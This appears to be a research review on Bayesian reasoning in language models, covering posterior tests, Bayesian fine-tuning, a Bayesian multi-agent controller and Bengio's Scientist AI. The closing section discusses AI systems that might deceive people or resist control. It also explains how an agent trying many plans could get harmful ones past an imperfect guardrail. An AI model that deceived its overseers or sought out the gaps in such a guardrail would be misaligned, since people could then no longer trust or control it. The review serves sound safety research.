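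The test counts even tiny discrepancies, and the models' answers were partly random, so two separate answers would seldom add up to exactly 100%. The high rates show that a model has no single set of beliefs that stays the same across conversations, but they don't show that the models would lose much money.

The researchers then compared the models' posteriors with the correct ones. They invented families of proteins so that no model could have memorised the answers, and put the prior, the probability distributions and the experimental results in the prompt. In one case, a measurement of −1.47 left two plausible candidates, with averages of −0.78 and 0.94. The correct posterior for the closer one is 97%. Gemma 4 31B gave it 64% when it had to answer immediately and 97% when it could reason first. With reasoning, the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short, and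 the models often rechecked a correct result for thousands of words.

In a harder version, the posterior has no closed form, so the correct values are themselves estimates from a simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in one such case:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
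| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

With reasoning alone, the model identified the need for a simulation but could not run one and made up the result. When told not to simulate, it replaced uncertain quantities with their averages and assigned zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance, which meant that updating by Bayes' rule could never have restored them. With code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein and averaged the likelihoods.

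Finally, the models chose which experiment to do next, in the protein task and in a game of 20 Questions about animals. Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did. Gemma 4 31B matched the exact agent in the simpler protein task when it used reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it in the harder one when it used code. In 20 Questions, reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it for every model.

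This is strong evidence that current systems can do Bayesian calculations that earlier systems failed at. But the protein prompts supplied exact likelihoods and a complete list of hypotheses, one of them true, so they tested computation rather than the choice of a hypothesis class. 20 Questions is closer to an open-ended problem, because nobody can list every animal. In that game, the model proposed new animals after each answer, which Filbry and colleagues call a "necessary deviation from strict Bayesian updating". They took the likelihoods from the model itself, so the comparison of posteriors shows whether the model's beliefs about animals are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct.

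### Training a model to update

A system that makes thousands of small decisions may not have time to reason at length about each one. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to update without such reasoning. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. Each of 624 simulated users has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An exact Bayesian program that starts with equal weights on all 624 possibilities picks the user's favourite 81% of the time after five rounds. Human volunteers were right 47% of the time with a subset of the users, and random guessing gives 33%.

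Qiu and colleagues trained three models in two ways. One set of examples showed an assistant that always knew the right flight. The other showed the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds:

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
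| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training a model to imitate the Bayesian guesses worked better than training it to imitate the right answers. A likely reason is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences the assistant can't yet know, so a model trained on it learns to commit too early. The Bayesian guesses follow from the evidence so far. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), by two of the researchers, reports that the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products online.

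Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal workings of the trained Gemma model. Its recommendations matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When they differed, the model usually favoured the program's second choice. The researchers could read approximate beliefs about the user from the model's middle layers, and could partly change its recommendations by altering those layers. Transferring these beliefs into the version trained on correct answers improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first model. The first model therefore seems to have learned some of the program's calculation as well as its results.

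The training also passes on the Bayesian program's assumptions. Every simulated user has one of the 624 sets of preferences and, in the standard task, always picks the best flight. A real user who tends to pick whatever is at the top of the list doesn't fit these assumptions, and a model that imitated the program perfectly would make the same errors about that user.

A model can also imitate a teacher accurately without reasoning well. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate several teachers that ask questions, one of which was a large language model. In a task about films, the language-model teacher asked the most informative question in only 0.2% of cases, but the models trained to imitate it had the lowest prediction error because it was the easiest teacher to predict.

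### A Bayesian controller

Papamarkou and colleagues propose leaving the language models unchanged and putting the Bayesian reasoning in a controller that directs them. The controller keeps a probability for something that matters to the decision, such as whether a piece of code works. It treats each message from a language model or tool as evidence, and gathers more only if the expected benefit outweighs the resources needed to get it. A language model's probabilities for its next words are a poor substitute for the controller's probability, because uncertainty about how to phrase an answer may be high when uncertainty about its content is low, or the reverse.

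Suppose the controller gives some new code a 0.6 chance of passing its tests. A checking agent issues warnings about 20% of code that passes and 70% of code that fails. After a warning, the calculation is

P(pass | warning) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30

A second agent then repeats the warning, but it has only copied the first. If the controller treats the two warnings as independent, it multiplies by the same likelihoods again and its belief falls from 0.30 to 0.11, which can change its decision. Suppose running the tests costs 5 and rewriting the code costs 20. At 0.30, testing first costs 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19 on average, so it is better than rewriting immediately. At 0.11, testing first appears to cost almost 23, so the controller rewrites the code without testing it.

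Papamarkou and colleagues propose several remedies. The controller can make the likelihood of each message depend on the earlier ones. If the second warning copies the first, it was certain to appear whether or not the code works, so the belief would stay at 0.30. The controller can also model an error that several agents share, or raise each agent's likelihood to a power below 1, which acts as a learning rate for that source. A power of 1/2 for both warnings also gives 0.30. But if the two agents were independent, the correct belief would be 0.11, and the same power would make the controller too cautious in updating.

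One of their suggestions is to set the powers by exponential weights, which give more weight to agents with lower log loss on past tasks. This rewards accuracy but doesn't detect copying, since two accurate agents that copy each other will both get high weights. The formula also adds up each agent's losses over all its own calls. An agent with 100 good forecasts at 0.1 nats each has a total loss of 10, while an agent with two poor forecasts at 1 nat each has a total loss of 2 and so gets more weight. Averaging the losses would fix this.

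The controller has to learn its likelihoods from records of past messages and outcomes, which can go out of date. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend recalibrating the likelihoods regularly. If calibration gets worse, they recommend that the controller trust messages less, decline to act or call a person. They also accept that calculating the exact value of more information is often infeasible, and propose estimating it by looking only one step ahead or by training a predictor.

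Their example of a system failure shows a harder problem, which arises when the true cause is not among those the controller considers. Agents inspect logs and recent code changes, and the controller divides its belief among a memory leak, a timing bug and a change in an outside service. It calls a person if it remains very uncertain. But if ten messages each happen to fit the memory leak twice as well as either of the other causes, the controller becomes 99.8% sure of the leak and calls nobody. Learning each agent's reliability doesn't help, because the agents reported accurately.

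Some researchers see no need for such a controller. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and fixed workflows do well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities limits them. Other researchers would use reinforcement learning or methods that guard against the worst case, neither of which needs a posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that explicit beliefs become more useful as tasks get longer, mistakes get more serious and the system has more tools to choose from. A controller with a posterior can also estimate what it would gain by asking another agent or a person. This is plausible, but their paper offers design patterns and no experiments.

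Filbry and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they reran BED-LLM, a system for 20 Questions that asks a language model only for small, isolated judgments and does the rest of the Bayesian calculation in ordinary code. Reasoning models that handled the whole procedure identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM did, and sometimes more often. Filbry and colleagues would still store an explicit belief state outside the model, because it keeps beliefs consistent across conversations and lets people inspect them.

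### Writing a model for each question

Someone has to choose a controller's hypotheses. Participants at the seminar that Fortuin and colleagues organised suggested that language models could serve as priors, or learn structured models and programs. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum makes a related argument for combining language with probabilistic programs, short programs that describe how chance produces data.

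In 2025 Lionel Wong, Tenenbaum and colleagues built a system of this kind, called a Model Synthesis Architecture. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model reads the question and recalls background knowledge that seems relevant.
2. It writes a small probabilistic program containing only the variables that matter for this question.
3. A standard inference algorithm runs the program on the stated evidence and computes the posterior.

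For the slow website, the language model could add a cause that the original list left out, a program copying every page. If it gives the copier a prior of 0.2 and a 0.5 chance of slowing the site only at night, and gives the other causes a 0.01 chance of doing so, the posterior for the copier is 93%. Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, the copier is specific enough to have a likelihood that someone can question and test. But the posterior depends on the language model's numbers. With a prior of 0.002, it would be only 9%.

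Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about sporting contests, some with unusual details that no fixed model would have covered. Its judgments were closer to people's than those of the same language model on its own, whether that model answered directly or reasoned in words first. This supports the system as an account of how people think, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, because they were compared with human judgments.

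Small models also require much less computation for inference, since a program with five yes-or-no variables has only 32 combinations. But the system can no longer guarantee that its answers to different questions agree. Each program follows the laws of probability, but programs written for related questions may start from incompatible priors. The Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues found across separate conversations suggest that this is a real risk. If the system rewrites a program after seeing that it fits the data badly, it uses the same data twice, as a human modeller might.

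### Scientist AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which has no goals and is built around approximate Bayesian reasoning. They intend it as a safer alternative to AI systems trained to pursue goals, which they worry will deceive people or resist control. One part generates explanations of the data and gives them probabilities that approximate a Bayesian posterior. The other answers questions by averaging over those explanations. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the probability of harm is too high.

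Keeping many explanations matters for a guardrail. Suppose one explanation has a posterior probability of 0.95 and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and another has a posterior probability of 0.05 and gives it a 30% chance. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is about 1.6%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. A system that kept only the more probable explanation would put the risk at 0.1% and allow it.

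A more cautious guardrail considers every explanation that is still plausible. Papamarkou and colleagues cite work by Bengio and colleagues that derives limits on harmful actions in this way. The previous section's rule for deciding which hypotheses remain credible shows why such a limit can work. With a probability of at least 95%, the mixture never gives the data more than 20 times the probability that the true explanation gives them, so if the true explanation has a prior weight of w, its posterior never falls below w/20. If w is 0.01, a guardrail that considers every explanation with a posterior of at least 0.0005 will very probably include the true one. But up to 2,000 explanations can pass that threshold, and any of them could block a harmless action.

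This argument requires the true explanation to be among those the system considers, so misspecification is the most serious known failure for Scientist AI. If every explanation leaves out the way an action does harm, they can all imply that the action is safe. Bengio and colleagues answer that the system would generate explanations instead of choosing from a fixed list, with a prior that favours simple ones. That makes it less likely that the true explanation is missing, but the guarantee covers only explanations that the generator can produce and gives enough weight.

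To reduce the computation required, the Scientist AI proposal trains a neural network to approximate the posterior, so that more computing power brings it closer to the right probabilities. Like the guarantees of logical induction, this one holds only in the limit and doesn't specify how long it will take to get close. Errors also matter more when another system is searching for actions that the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 such plans will find about ten that get through. Although Scientist AI has no goals, people act on its answers, so those answers can change the world it describes.

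Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Some of the necessary parts had become more realistic by late 2026, since language models using code could approximate a difficult posterior over a short list of hypotheses. In the tests that showed this, however, the researchers wrote the hypotheses and the likelihoods, and Scientist AI would have to produce both itself.
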